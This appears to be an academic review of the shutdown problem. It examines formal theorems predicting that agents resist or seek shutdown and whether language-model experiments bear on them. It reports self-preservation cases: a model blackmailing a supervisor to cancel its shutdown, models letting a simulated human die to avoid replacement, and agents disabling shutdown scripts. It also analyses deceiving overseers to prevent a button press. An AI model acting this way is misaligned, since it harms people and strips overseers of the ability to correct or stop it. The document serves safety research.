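# Whether shutdown resistance in language-model agents tests the formal shutdown theorems

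## The shutdown problem and the question of evidence

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when its operators tell it to, does not interfere with their decision to tell it, and otherwise does its work well. It comes from AI safety research, where it is a small test case for the larger worry that a capable system with the wrong goals might work against the people trying to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) set out the problem formally and proved two short theorems about it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proved more general theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they have to give something up to do so.

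In 2015, when the shutdown problem was still hypothetical, Soares and colleagues remarked that programmers can easily make a simple agent stop at the press of a button, and that problems arise only once an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the people near the button. Since 2024, experimenters have reported language models that do things of this kind. Some commentators see these reports as support for the older theory. Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down*, an article on tests of OpenAI's o1 by the evaluation group Apollo, concluded that the findings "add credence" to a danger that Stuart Russell and other experts had worried about for years. TRT World carried former OpenAI employee Steven Adler's explanation that surviving is an important instrumental step towards many of the goals a model could pursue.

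Theorists derived that many agents would resist shutdown, and experimenters then found models that resisted it. Hardly anyone disputes this finding. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is sceptical of the larger conclusions people draw from it, but expects even opponents to grant that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. It is much less clear what the finding implies about the theorems, even though they appear to have predicted it.

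### What the problem asks for

Thornley's statement of the problem has three clauses. The designer wants an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues goals competently.

The third clause rules out trivial solutions, since a machine that does nothing satisfies the other two. Thornley worries that if the only agents we can switch off are useless, developers will build useful ones that we can't switch off. The ban on *causing* the press is needed for agents that rate their own shutdown very highly. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent, if it cannot reach the button, might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it.

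Their original list was longer and more technical. It had five requirements on the agent's utility function (the numerical score the agent tries to maximize), including one that any new agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Thorstad instead replaces Thornley's button with a shutdown request and drops the ban on causing shutdown, because he sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent that asks its operators to switch it off when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The first change suits the experiments, which mostly use messages, scripts and planned replacements.

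### Preventing an order and ignoring one

An agent can keep running against its operators' wishes in two ways. One is prevention, where the agent acts beforehand so that nobody orders the shutdown or the shutdown does not happen. The other is non-compliance, where the order arrives and the agent fails to stop. "Shutdown resistance" covers both, whatever the cause.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, build this separation into a formal model. Their agent makes two decisions, with a human's request in between. The earlier decision may influence whether the human asks for shutdown, and the later one settles whether the agent obeys. Their running example is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to leave (prevention), or it might open a new chat window after the user has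 asked (non-compliance). Carey and Everitt define obedience as

$$P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1,$$

where $H=0$ is a request to shut down, $S=0$ is the shutdown itself, and "do" means that we set the request by hand, whatever the agent did earlier to influence it. A chatbot can be perfectly obedient in this sense and still mislead its user so thoroughly that no request ever comes.

The theorems of Thornley and of Soares and colleagues concern whether an agent tries to prevent or cause a shutdown order. In Thornley's setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it, but once the button is pressed, the agent stops at once and has no option to disobey. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent can act after the press, but it still stops because the designers have given shutdown the higher score. An experiment that records only whether a model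 stops when told therefore tests the first clause of the shutdown problem, about which these theorems make no prediction. An agent that can ignore an order without any downside gains nothing by working to prevent it, so a model may show one kind of resistance without the other.

### Language models as agents

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to continue text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs the commands it issues and returns the results as more text, repeating this until the task ends. In *Instrumental Choices*, for example, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models tasks in computer terminals that contained tools, logs and policy documents. In one task, the agent has to finish some analyses before a virtual machine is decommissioned. It can ask for an extension through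 the official tool or tamper with the shutdown controls to keep the machine usable.

A model receives text instructions from several sources. The system prompt holds standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, the user prompt holds the request for the current session, and the environment adds messages as the model works. Any of these can conflict with the others, and their wording may not settle which takes priority. Many models also write working text, called a reasoning trace, before they act. Researchers read these traces for clues to why a model acted as it did, but a trace may not faithfully reflect how the model arrived at its action. This is one reason Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues scored their agents by changes in the environment and kept the traces for auditing and interpretation.

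The experiments differ considerably. Thorstad recounts a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is prevention. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib 2025) describes other Anthropic simulations that also show prevention, in which some models let a simulated human die to avoid shutdown or replacement.

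At the other end, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between the answers KEEP and STOP in synthetic shutdown scenarios. The model has no supervisor to blackmail and no script to edit, so the test can detect at most a refusal to stop. The study that Thorstad treats as the most comprehensive so far falls somewhere in between. In that study, models working through a set of maths problems learned that their next request would trigger a shutdown script. A model that disables the script prevents a shutdown, and if its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it also fails to comply.

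### The informal argument

The idea that machines might resist shutdown is older than the theorems and much simpler. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and that self-protection is one of them. His standard illustration, which Omohundro (2009) gave in *AGI-08 Talk*, is a chess-playing robot that picks whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess once it is off, so it rates any action that lets someone turn it off very low and chooses another. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced this argument to a single conditional and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding it.

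The argument works the same way if the robot's goal is fetching coffee or sorting invoices instead of playing chess, and it doesn't require the robot to fear death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general thesis in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. The thesis is that some means raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in operation is the usual first example. Soares and colleagues start from the same idea, writing that an agent with almost any utility function has incentives to prevent its own shutdown. They cite Omohundro for this claim, and their own theorems are much narrower.

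Thorstad points out that even if staying on would help an agent achieve some goal, the agent may not try to stay on, because it may have other goals as well. An agent that aims to finish a report and also to respect its user's wishes has a reason to continue and, if the user wants it to stop, a reason to stop. The argument doesn't establish which reason is stronger, so predicting what the agent will do requires further assumptions about its goals and how it balances them. I think Thorstad is right, but the objection weakens Omohundro's version less than it might seem to, because "unless explicitly counteracted" already allows for exceptions.

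### What a theorem adds

A theorem avoids this imprecision by stating all its assumptions. It has the form "if an agent meets these conditions, then it behaves in this way." The earliest shutdown theorem, from Soares and colleagues, is simple enough to illustrate with invented numbers.

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility. That is, it scores every outcome, averages the scores by how probable the outcomes are, and takes the action with the highest average. If nobody presses the button, its score depends on its work. If somebody does, it shuts down and receives a fixed score $c$. It can work honestly, in which case the work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers leave the button alone. Or it can spend some effort on deceiving them. The work is then worth only 9, but the chance of an untouched button rises to 90%. The averages are

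$$\text{honest: } 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c \qquad \text{deceptive: } 0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c,$$

and deception comes out ahead whenever $c$ is below 7.75. Soares and colleagues prove that there is always some such threshold, for any action that costs the agent something in its work and makes a press less likely. They prove the reverse as well: if $c$ is high enough, the agent will prefer a costly action that makes a press *more* likely.

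No observation of a machine could overturn this result, but it holds only for agents that maximise expected utility, have a utility function built in this way, and can take an action of this sort. Thornley's conditions are weaker and so cover a wider class of agents, but his results are also conditional. He notes that we can be no more confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone than we are that it violates at least one of the conditions. A designer can use this to decide what to change, but it doesn't establish whether an existing system meets the conditions.

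### Three questions

People who connect the experiments with the theorems tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether a theorem is true, whether it applies to these models, and whether it explains the models' behavior.

Checking the proof shows whether the theorem is true, regardless of how many models accept shutdown or use blackmail to avoid it.

Whether the theorems apply to language models depends on whether the models meet their conditions, which is an empirical question. Thornley's conditions are mostly about preferences, for instance that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The agent only has to act as if it has preferences, whether or not anything inside it deserves the name. But the conditions describe a pattern across a great many choices, and one alarming transcript contains very few of them. Thornley does mention language models that express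 a desire to avoid shutdown, but he does so in a footnote, as grounds for concern about the digital agents that people are likely to build from such models, and not as a test of his theorems.

Even if the conditions hold, a particular act of resistance may have some other cause. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues write that an instrumentally useful action does not by itself show that the model chose it for instrumental reasons, because ambiguous instructions or learned associations could produce the same action. They report such behaviour in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), classifying the actions by type without attributing a cause. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* likewise cautions that its KEEP answers do not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention.

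The informal argument could also explain an episode to which the theorem does not apply. Suppose a model disables a shutdown script because it has worked out that the script would stop it from finishing its task. This is almost exactly the chess robot's reasoning. But the same model might choose so inconsistently across situations that it fails Thornley's conditions. Adler's remark about survival as an instrumental step could then be entirely correct about the model, even though the episode would not be an instance of the theorem.

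## Theorems about an agent's preferences over shutdown

In the numerical example above, the agent deceived its programmers whenever its score for being shut down was below 7.75. That figure comes from a general formula in the proof by Soares and colleagues. Let $v$ be the worth of the deceptive agent's work if the button stays untouched, and $\chi$ the amount by which this falls short of honest work. Let $p$ be the chance of an untouched button under honest work, and $\delta$ the amount by which deception raises that chance. The agent deceives whenever its score for shutdown is below

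$$\zeta = v - \frac{p\,\chi}{\delta},$$

which in the example is $9 - (0.5 \times 1)/0.4 = 7.75$.

The upper threshold works the same way. Suppose the agent could instead provoke its programmers into pressing the button, which lowers the value of its work to 9 and the chance of an untouched button to 10%. It will do this once its score for shutdown exceeds 10.25. Between 7.75 and 10.25 it works honestly, but only because manipulation makes its work less valuable. If each kind of manipulation lowered that value by 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range would run from 9.775 to 10.025. As the reduction approaches zero, the range narrows to 10, exactly what the agent expects from carrying on. The designer would also have to keep the score there as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the case of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, which gives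 it a reason to stay on.

Thornley's three theorems ask for less: an agent can meet the conditions of the first without having a utility function at all.

### The choice at the button

In Thornley's framework, the agent takes an action at each time step, and that action and the current state determine the probability of each possible next state. A trajectory is a full sequence of these states and actions. A lottery is a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each. These probabilities are the agent's beliefs and may be wrong. The framework has no reward function because it describes an agent that has finished training.

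The framework treats the agent as if it ranks lotteries. Given two lotteries, the agent may prefer one, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one nor counts them as equally good. The framework also assumes that the agent never takes an action if it strictly prefers another available one.

A *shutdown-influencing state* is a state in which the agent has three options:

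- **Prevent:** try to stop anyone pressing the button. The agent then gives a press probability $f$.
- **Leave:** do nothing to the button. A press has probability $g$.
- **Cause:** try to bring about a press, which then has probability $h$.

The probabilities satisfy $0 \le f < g < h \le 1$. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down at once, and otherwise it carries on. The three actions differ only in these probabilities. None of them changes what would happen after a press or without one, and none uses time or energy that the agent could have put into its work. It is unrealistic to assume that tampering with the button takes no time or energy, and the Third Theorem is meant to deal with this.

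### The First Theorem

The First Theorem connects what an agent prefers to what it does at the button. If it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, it reliably chooses Prevent. If it prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button, it reliably chooses Cause. The theorem holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence.** Whether the agent prefers X to Y does not depend on what else is on offer.
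- **Backward Induction.** The agent thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would get or choose after a press and after no press, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** If two trajectories match in everything except what the agent chose to do at the button, the agent is indifferent between them.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between two prizes, it doesn't mind when probability moves from one to the other.
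- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of X (with Y as the alternative) to a lower one.

The condition about button manipulation only rules out preferences about the tampering itself, apart from its effects. The agent can still care a great deal about whether anyone presses the button.

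A trajectory includes the agent's past actions, so there are three unpressed outcomes, depending on whether the agent chose Prevent, Leave or Cause, and three pressed outcomes for the same reason. The unpressed outcomes differ only in what the agent did at the button, so the two indifference conditions make the agent indifferent among them, and likewise among the pressed outcomes. By transitivity, if the agent prefers unpressed to pressed after one of the actions, it does so after all three. For the rest of the proof, we can therefore write $U$ for the unpressed outcome and $P$ for the pressed one.

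By Backward Induction, the agent sees its three actions as three mixtures of the same two ingredients:

$$\text{Prevent: } fP + (1-f)U \qquad \text{Leave: } gP + (1-g)U \qquad \text{Cause: } hP + (1-h)U.$$

Since $f$ is the smallest of the three probabilities, Prevent gives the highest chance of $U$. If the agent prefers $U$ to $P$, Better Chances implies that it prefers Prevent to both alternatives. An agent never takes an action when it strictly prefers another, so it chooses Prevent. If it prefers $P$ to $U$, the same argument shows that it chooses Cause.

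For example, let $f = 0.1$, $g = 0.5$ and $h = 0.9$, and suppose the agent maximises expected value. If the unpressed outcome is worth 10 and the pressed one 4, Prevent is worth $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.4$. The table also shows the results with the two values swapped.

| Value of the outcomes | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpressed 10, pressed 4 | 9.4 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Unpressed 4, pressed 10 | 4.6 | 7 | 9.4 |

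The First Theorem applies equally to agents that resist shutdown and agents that seek it, so it is not really about self-preservation. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends deliberately building agents that seek shutdown, partly because an agent that worked out how to escape human control would then switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Such an agent might still manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it looks.

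The numbers are only an illustration. The theorem requires preferences between lotteries, not scores or averages, and the strength of those preferences doesn't matter. If the pressed outcome were worth 9.99 and the unpressed one 10, the agent would still choose Prevent, because tampering carries no penalty and even a tiny gain is enough.

If the agent has no preference either way, then by the same reasoning it has no preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause, and so no reason to tamper. How much tampering the First Theorem predicts therefore depends on how often agents have a preference about the button.

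### The Second Theorem

Thornley's answer to that question uses a condition called Completeness, which requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that meets this condition has no preferential gaps. A person torn between a career in law and one in music may have such a gap. A simple test is to make one option slightly better, for example by adding £100 to the lawyer's salary. A person who had been exactly indifferent would now prefer law, so someone who is still torn has a gap.

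The Second Theorem applies to agents that satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it prefers any improvement on X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. The same holds with X and Y swapped. This is because Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y, and by Transitivity it must then rank both the same way against any third option.

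This theorem is a general fact about complete and transitive rankings, and it doesn't mention shutdown. It becomes relevant to shutdown when we apply it to trajectories of different lengths, because pressing the shutdown button makes a trajectory shorter. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its trajectory can be short or long, and in either case it can discover between 0 and 5 facts. Among trajectories of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one, and the theorem limits how many of these pairs the agent can lack a preference between.

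The agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs of short and long trajectories. Suppose it is indifferent between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 2. It prefers a long trajectory with 3 facts to the long one with 2, so it must also prefer the long trajectory with 3 facts to the short one. By the same reasoning, it prefers the short trajectory to a long one with 1 fact. Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long trajectory, and there are only six short ones. That leaves at least 30 pairs in which the agent prefers one length to the other.

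An agent that cares only about the number of facts reaches this limit. It is indifferent in the six pairs with equal counts. Of the other 30, it prefers the long trajectory in 15 and the short one in 15. The split would probably be less even in real situations, since an agent that runs for longer usually has more time to find facts. But the even split shows that an agent can want to influence its button in both directions without caring about shutdown itself.

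Thornley calls his example "unduly precise". A useful agent doesn't need exactly these preferences, as long as it generally prefers more facts to fewer. He argues that, under the theorem's conditions, an agent with many preferences among trajectories of the same length will still have many among trajectories of different lengths. By the First Theorem, it then has reason to tamper whenever it can do so without giving anything up.

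### The Third Theorem

Tampering with a shutdown button usually sets an agent back. For example, an agent that spends ten minutes disabling the button loses ten minutes of work. The Third Theorem shows why Thornley thinks we can't count on such losses to deter tampering.

He assumes we can put a number on how far the agent achieves its goals at each step, and he writes trajectories as lists of these numbers. For example, $\langle 6, 2, \text{shutdown}\rangle$ describes an agent that achieves 6 at the first step and 2 at the second, and shuts down at the third because someone pressed the button. A condition called Pareto Indifference justifies this notation. Under it, the agent is indifferent between any two trajectories with the same numbers at every step and the same time of shutdown.

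The main ingredient is patience. A *perfectly patient* agent doesn't care when it achieves things, so it is indifferent between any two lists that contain the same numbers in a different order. *Minimal patience* asks for much less. It requires at least one case, with numbers $i$ and $j$ at an earlier and a later step and some positive $e$, $k$ and $l$, in which

$$\langle i-e,\; j+ke\rangle \succ \langle i, j\rangle \quad\text{and}\quad \langle i, j\rangle \succ \langle i+e,\; j-le\rangle,$$

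where $\succ$ means "the agent prefers". In words, the agent would accept $e$ less now in return for $ke$ more later, and it would turn down $e$ more now if that cost it $le$ later. (Thornley's version also allows any stretch of steps before, between and after these two.)

In $\langle i, \text{shutdown}\rangle$, someone presses the button before the later step. By Completeness, the agent either prefers one of $\langle i, j\rangle$ and $\langle i, \text{shutdown}\rangle$ to the other or is indifferent between them.

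If it likes staying on at least as much as shutting down, Transitivity joins this ranking to the left half of the patience condition and gives

$$\langle i-e,\; j+ke\rangle \succ \langle i, \text{shutdown}\rangle.$$

The agent would achieve less now if this meant that it was still running later. If it likes shutting down at least as much as staying on, the right half gives

$$\langle i, \text{shutdown}\rangle \succ \langle i+e,\; j-le\rangle,$$

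so the agent would give up something now in order to be off later. An indifferent agent has both of these preferences.

For the fact-finding agent, Thornley assumes that a final step with no discoveries is worth the same as no step at all. A reasonably useful agent, he suggests, should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. It follows that

$$\langle 0, 101, \text{shutdown}\rangle \succ \langle 50, 0, \text{shutdown}\rangle \sim \langle 50, \text{shutdown}\rangle,$$

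where $\sim$ marks indifference. The agent would give up 50 facts at the first step if this kept it running long enough to find 101 at the second. A perfectly patient agent that wants more facts would give up 100.

The reverse case requires an agent that expects to do worse by continuing. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units now and −5 later, and would rather shut down before the later step. Suppose it is also patient enough to refuse 2 extra units now if taking them would lower the later figure to −10. It then prefers $\langle 10, \text{shutdown}\rangle$ to $\langle 12, -10\rangle$, so it would give up 2 units at the first step to be shut down before the second.

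The full theorem also shows that a more patient agent will sacrifice more at the start to tamper with its shutdown, given the same later gain, because it needs a smaller rate of return, $k$, on what it gives up. Thornley worries about this trade-off between patience and safe shutdown, since agents become less useful as they become less patient. He considers training agents to be impatient by rewarding them less for later achievements, and finds the idea promising. But an agent with some patience left would still tamper if the sacrifice were small enough, so the method works only if tampering always requires more than the agent is willing to give up.

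### What the proofs leave open

The proofs establish how an agent ranks trajectories, and the Third Theorem in particular implies less about behaviour than its informal summary suggests. It compares a trajectory in which the agent is certainly running later with one in which it is certainly off. The comparison includes neither a button nor the probability that an attempt to prevent a press will succeed. Suppose the fact-finding agent expects to be shut down after the first step, and using that step to tamper with the button would give it only a 40% chance of staying on. If it values each option by the expected number of facts, tampering is worth $0.4 \times 101 = 40.4$ and honest work is worth 50, so it works honestly. Thornley proves the ranking and writes only that it "suggests" a willingness to spend resources on the button.

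Several other steps in his argument are judgements rather than theorems. One is that useful agents must be discriminating, meaning that they have many preferences among trajectories of the same length. He argues that we couldn't rely on an agent to discover facts if it didn't generally prefer discovering more of them. Another judgement is that useful agents must be patient. Every action starts a new step, so an agent without even minimal patience would look only one action ahead and seem to us to be "flailing wildly". Both judgements seem hard to deny, at least for agents that carry out long tasks.

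The word "often" is harder to assess in the claim that such agents will often try to prevent or cause a press. In the fact-finding example, the agent has a preference in at least 30 of 36 pairs. This doesn't mean that it will want to tamper five times out of six, because the count gives every pair equal weight, while an agent at work meets some choices constantly and others never. To tamper, the agent must also be able to affect the button and know that it can. Thornley mentions MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which we can shut down whatever its preferences, because it doesn't know about shutdown and can't prevent it. He limits his argument to agents powerful enough to interfere. The theorems don't establish how often these agents would find tampering worthwhile, which depends on their goals, their beliefs and the security of the button.

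It is also unclear whether useful agents will meet the theorems' conditions. Thorstad notes that philosophers and economists have disputed several of them as principles of rational choice. Binmore rejects Backward Induction, Temkin challenges Transitivity, and Sen challenges the idea that preferences never depend on which options are available. These disputes don't affect the proofs, but they weaken the case for assuming that any sufficiently capable agent will satisfy the conditions because rationality requires it.

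### Ways out of the conditions

For each condition, Thornley asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would keep the agent from tampering. He is pessimistic about most of the First Theorem's conditions. An agent that violated Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead, and Better Chances seems to be a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Useful agents might violate Transitivity or the condition on shifted probabilities, but he doesn't see how this would stop them from tampering. The remaining candidates are Option Set Independence, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and, for the other two theorems, Completeness. He has since explored violating Completeness as a way to create agents that don't resist shutdown.

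Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference gives up Option Set Independence. The designer corrects the agent's score for shutdown so that it always equals the score the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The value of shutting down then depends on the agent's other prospects, which Option Set Independence forbids. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down after a press and won't give up even the smallest amount of score merely to change the odds of a press. But they also proved that it won't give up even that much to make sure that any machinery it builds obeys shutdown commands.

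They also found a stranger failure. Before it knows whether anyone will press the button, the agent acts as though nobody will. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button on tails. An unpressed button would then mean heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10 and builds it.

The most natural way to avoid the First Theorem is to train the agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. The agent would then violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and the theorem would no longer apply. Thornley doubts that we could rely on this, mainly because the aversion might be too narrow. Suppose that developers penalise an agent whenever it blocks someone's path to the button, until it reliably steps aside. It may have learned not to interfere with shutdown, or only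 not to block people's paths. A capable agent could also argue people out of pressing the button, hide whatever would make them want to press it, recruit another agent to stand in the way, or build a decoy. Developers could train against each of these and still not know whether the agent had learned to avoid manipulation in general, particularly as no simple rule defines what counts as manipulation. Thornley wrote in 2024 that nobody understood AI systems well enough to tell whether an agent had learned the general aversion or a narrower one.

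He also worries that the aversion might be too weak. It could outweigh every temptation in training and then fail in use, when the agent finds an opportunity far better than any it has seen. Soares and colleagues had already objected to a cruder version of the plan, in which the designer adds penalties for deception to the agent's utility function. They argued that if the agent still gains from misleading its programmers, the penalties give it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

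The Third Theorem makes these worries more pressing, because it doesn't assume that the agent is indifferent to tampering. If the aversion lowers the agent's score at the step where it tampers, the theorem still applies, and a patient agent may tamper despite the penalty. If the agent would never tamper, whatever it stood to gain, no finite drop in its score could represent the refusal, so it would have to violate Pareto Indifference or one of the other conditions. But none of this shows that trained aversion fails. Thornley argues that we couldn't be confident in it, which matters to a designer who wants a guarantee, but we can't use his argument to predict how an agent with such an aversion will behave.

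Thorstad argues the same point differently, using the example of his dog. The dog generally prefers eating what it finds on a walk to leaving it, but when told to drop it, its preference changes and it lets go. Thornley's agent faces a button that people may press, but nobody has yet asked it to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a human may make that request, and argues that this could change the result in two ways.

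First, a shutdown request gives the agent information. If people want the agent off, its work may be about to cause serious harm, and an agent that cares about the harm may now prefer the outcome where the button is pressed. The First Theorem still applies to this agent, but it predicts Cause instead of Prevent. Second, an agent that cares about what people want will distinguish between tampering after a request and tampering without one, so it is no longer indifferent to attempted manipulation and the theorem doesn't apply.

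The argument from information is strongest for catastrophes, which are Thorstad's subject. A request to stop halfway through a spreadsheet is weak evidence that the spreadsheet is dangerous. The argument from respect for people's wishes works just as well for the spreadsheet, but only if the agent gives that respect more weight than finishing the job. Thorstad replies that his opponents are making an assumption too. We would need to train a special aversion to tampering only if agents were otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop, and he thinks that this inclination needs its own argument. Thornley does argue that it is hard to create agents that always do what we want. That is a weaker claim, because an agent can fail to do what we want without being dangerous, and Thorstad gives his dog as an example.

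## Theorems about what most goals favour

Thornley's theorems establish what an agent with given preferences does at its shutdown button, but not which preferences a newly built agent is likely to have. A second family of theorems approaches that question by taking a fixed environment and counting how many of the goals an agent could have there are best achieved by a plan that avoids shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. There, a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the environment, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

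### Counting reward functions

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two exits. One leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. The other leads to a room where it can settle in any of three places, A, B or C. The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards collected on the way make no difference, and it goes to whichever of shutdown, A, B and C has the highest reward.

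If we draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. If the room has $n$ places, the probability is

$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which approaches 1 as the room grows. Turner and colleagues illustrate the point with the video game Pac-Man. A ghost waits on the player's left, and thousands of possible end states lie in the other directions. For most reward functions the best move is not to go left, although hardly any of those functions resemble the game's real score.

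The theorem doesn't need a probability distribution, because it counts rearrangements of a reward function's values. For example, if a reward function gives shutdown 9, A 5, B 2 and C 1, those four numbers can be arranged in 24 ways. Six put the 9 on shutdown, and 18 put it on A, B or C. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an *orbit*. They prove that for any single resting place, such as shutdown, every orbit has at least as many arrangements that favour ending up elsewhere as arrangements that favour ending up there. "Most" in their theorems means this sort of majority, with each arrangement counted once.

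The "power" in their title also has a technical meaning. A state's power is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state expects 1/2, while an agent that can choose which of two states to stay in expects 2/3. Avoiding shutdown counts as seeking power in this sense, but so does anything else that keeps useful options open. The definition doesn't mention other people, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when such behaviour would disempower anyone.

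The result depends on the agent being patient, as Thornley's Third Theorem does. An agent that cared only about its next state would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for the entrance to the room, and if we drew both from the same distribution, each would be higher half the time. Turner and colleagues have results for agents that discount the future, but these require a more symmetrical environment.

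Shutdown in this model is a state the agent can end up in. The model includes no one who can order a shutdown or press a button, so the theorem doesn't distinguish preventing shutdown from disobeying an order to shut down. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could. To apply the theorem to that case, we have to treat the people who could deactivate the agent as part of the environment.

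### Agents that do not optimise

No real system finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument doesn't need one that does. They consider any procedure that takes in a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if some fixed rearrangement turns every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B. If $n$ rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit

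$$\#(\text{settings that favour } B) \;\ge\; n \times \#(\text{settings that favour } A).$$

This also settled the earlier paper's conjecture that an exit leading to 500 times as many options should be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

In their example, Pac-Man has three possible ends, death, a cherry or an apple, which are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that maximises value survives in four of the six possible orders. An agent that *minimises* value also survives in four, because the lowest number is on a fruit just as often as the highest. The same holds for an agent that chooses at random but gives better outcomes higher odds. A satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, has a weaker tendency to survive. If it accepts anything worth at least 3, it always chooses a fruit in the two orders where death is worth 0, and it is equally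 likely to live or die in the other four.

A procedure is not retargetable if it always chooses death whatever its settings, or if it lacks the skill to reach the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an older learning algorithm that never gets out of the first room in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. No choice of reward could make it prefer the rooms beyond. They speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable because they can find and reach more outcomes, and that shutdown avoidance should therefore become more common as systems improve.

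In the same game, the result depends on what the rewards attach to. Suppose the player has five possible first actions and dies unless it climbs down the ladder. If rewards attach to the first action, four-fifths of the arrangements favour a fatal action, but if they attach to where the player ends up, most favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of retargetability less worrying and also less useful in practice. But the theorem applies to both kinds, so we can't use it to determine which one describes a given system.

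### Goals that training leaves open

Training rules out many goals, so a system's goals aren't drawn from the set of all reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the counting argument still holds given this. They suppose that a trained agent has some reward function, not necessarily the one its developers used, and that its behaviour in training was optimal for that function. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of reward functions that meet this condition, of which there are many, the training-compatible goal set.

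The agent then reaches a state it has never seen, where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there occurred in training, so training does not constrain their rewards. We can swap those rewards freely, and the result will still be compatible with training.

Suppose the reward is 6 for the shutdown state and 2 for a charging station next to the agent, where it can stay indefinitely. The agent has a discount factor of 0.5, meaning that each step of delay halves the value of a reward. In this model, shutdown pays its reward only once. Measured from the next step, the two options are worth

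$$\text{shut down: } 6 \qquad \text{stay: } 2 + 1 + 0.5 + \dots = 4,$$

so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 2 and staying is worth 12.

The swap is guaranteed to reverse the choice if the agent's visits to the station, discounted for delay, add up to more than one. Here they add up to two. If the station were two steps further away, they would add up to only 0.5, and the agent might choose shutdown both before and after the swap. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total for the distant station is 8.1, so the reversal is guaranteed again. Krakovna and Kramar assume weak discounting because more places meet this condition when the agent cares more about the future. If $n$ places meet it, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

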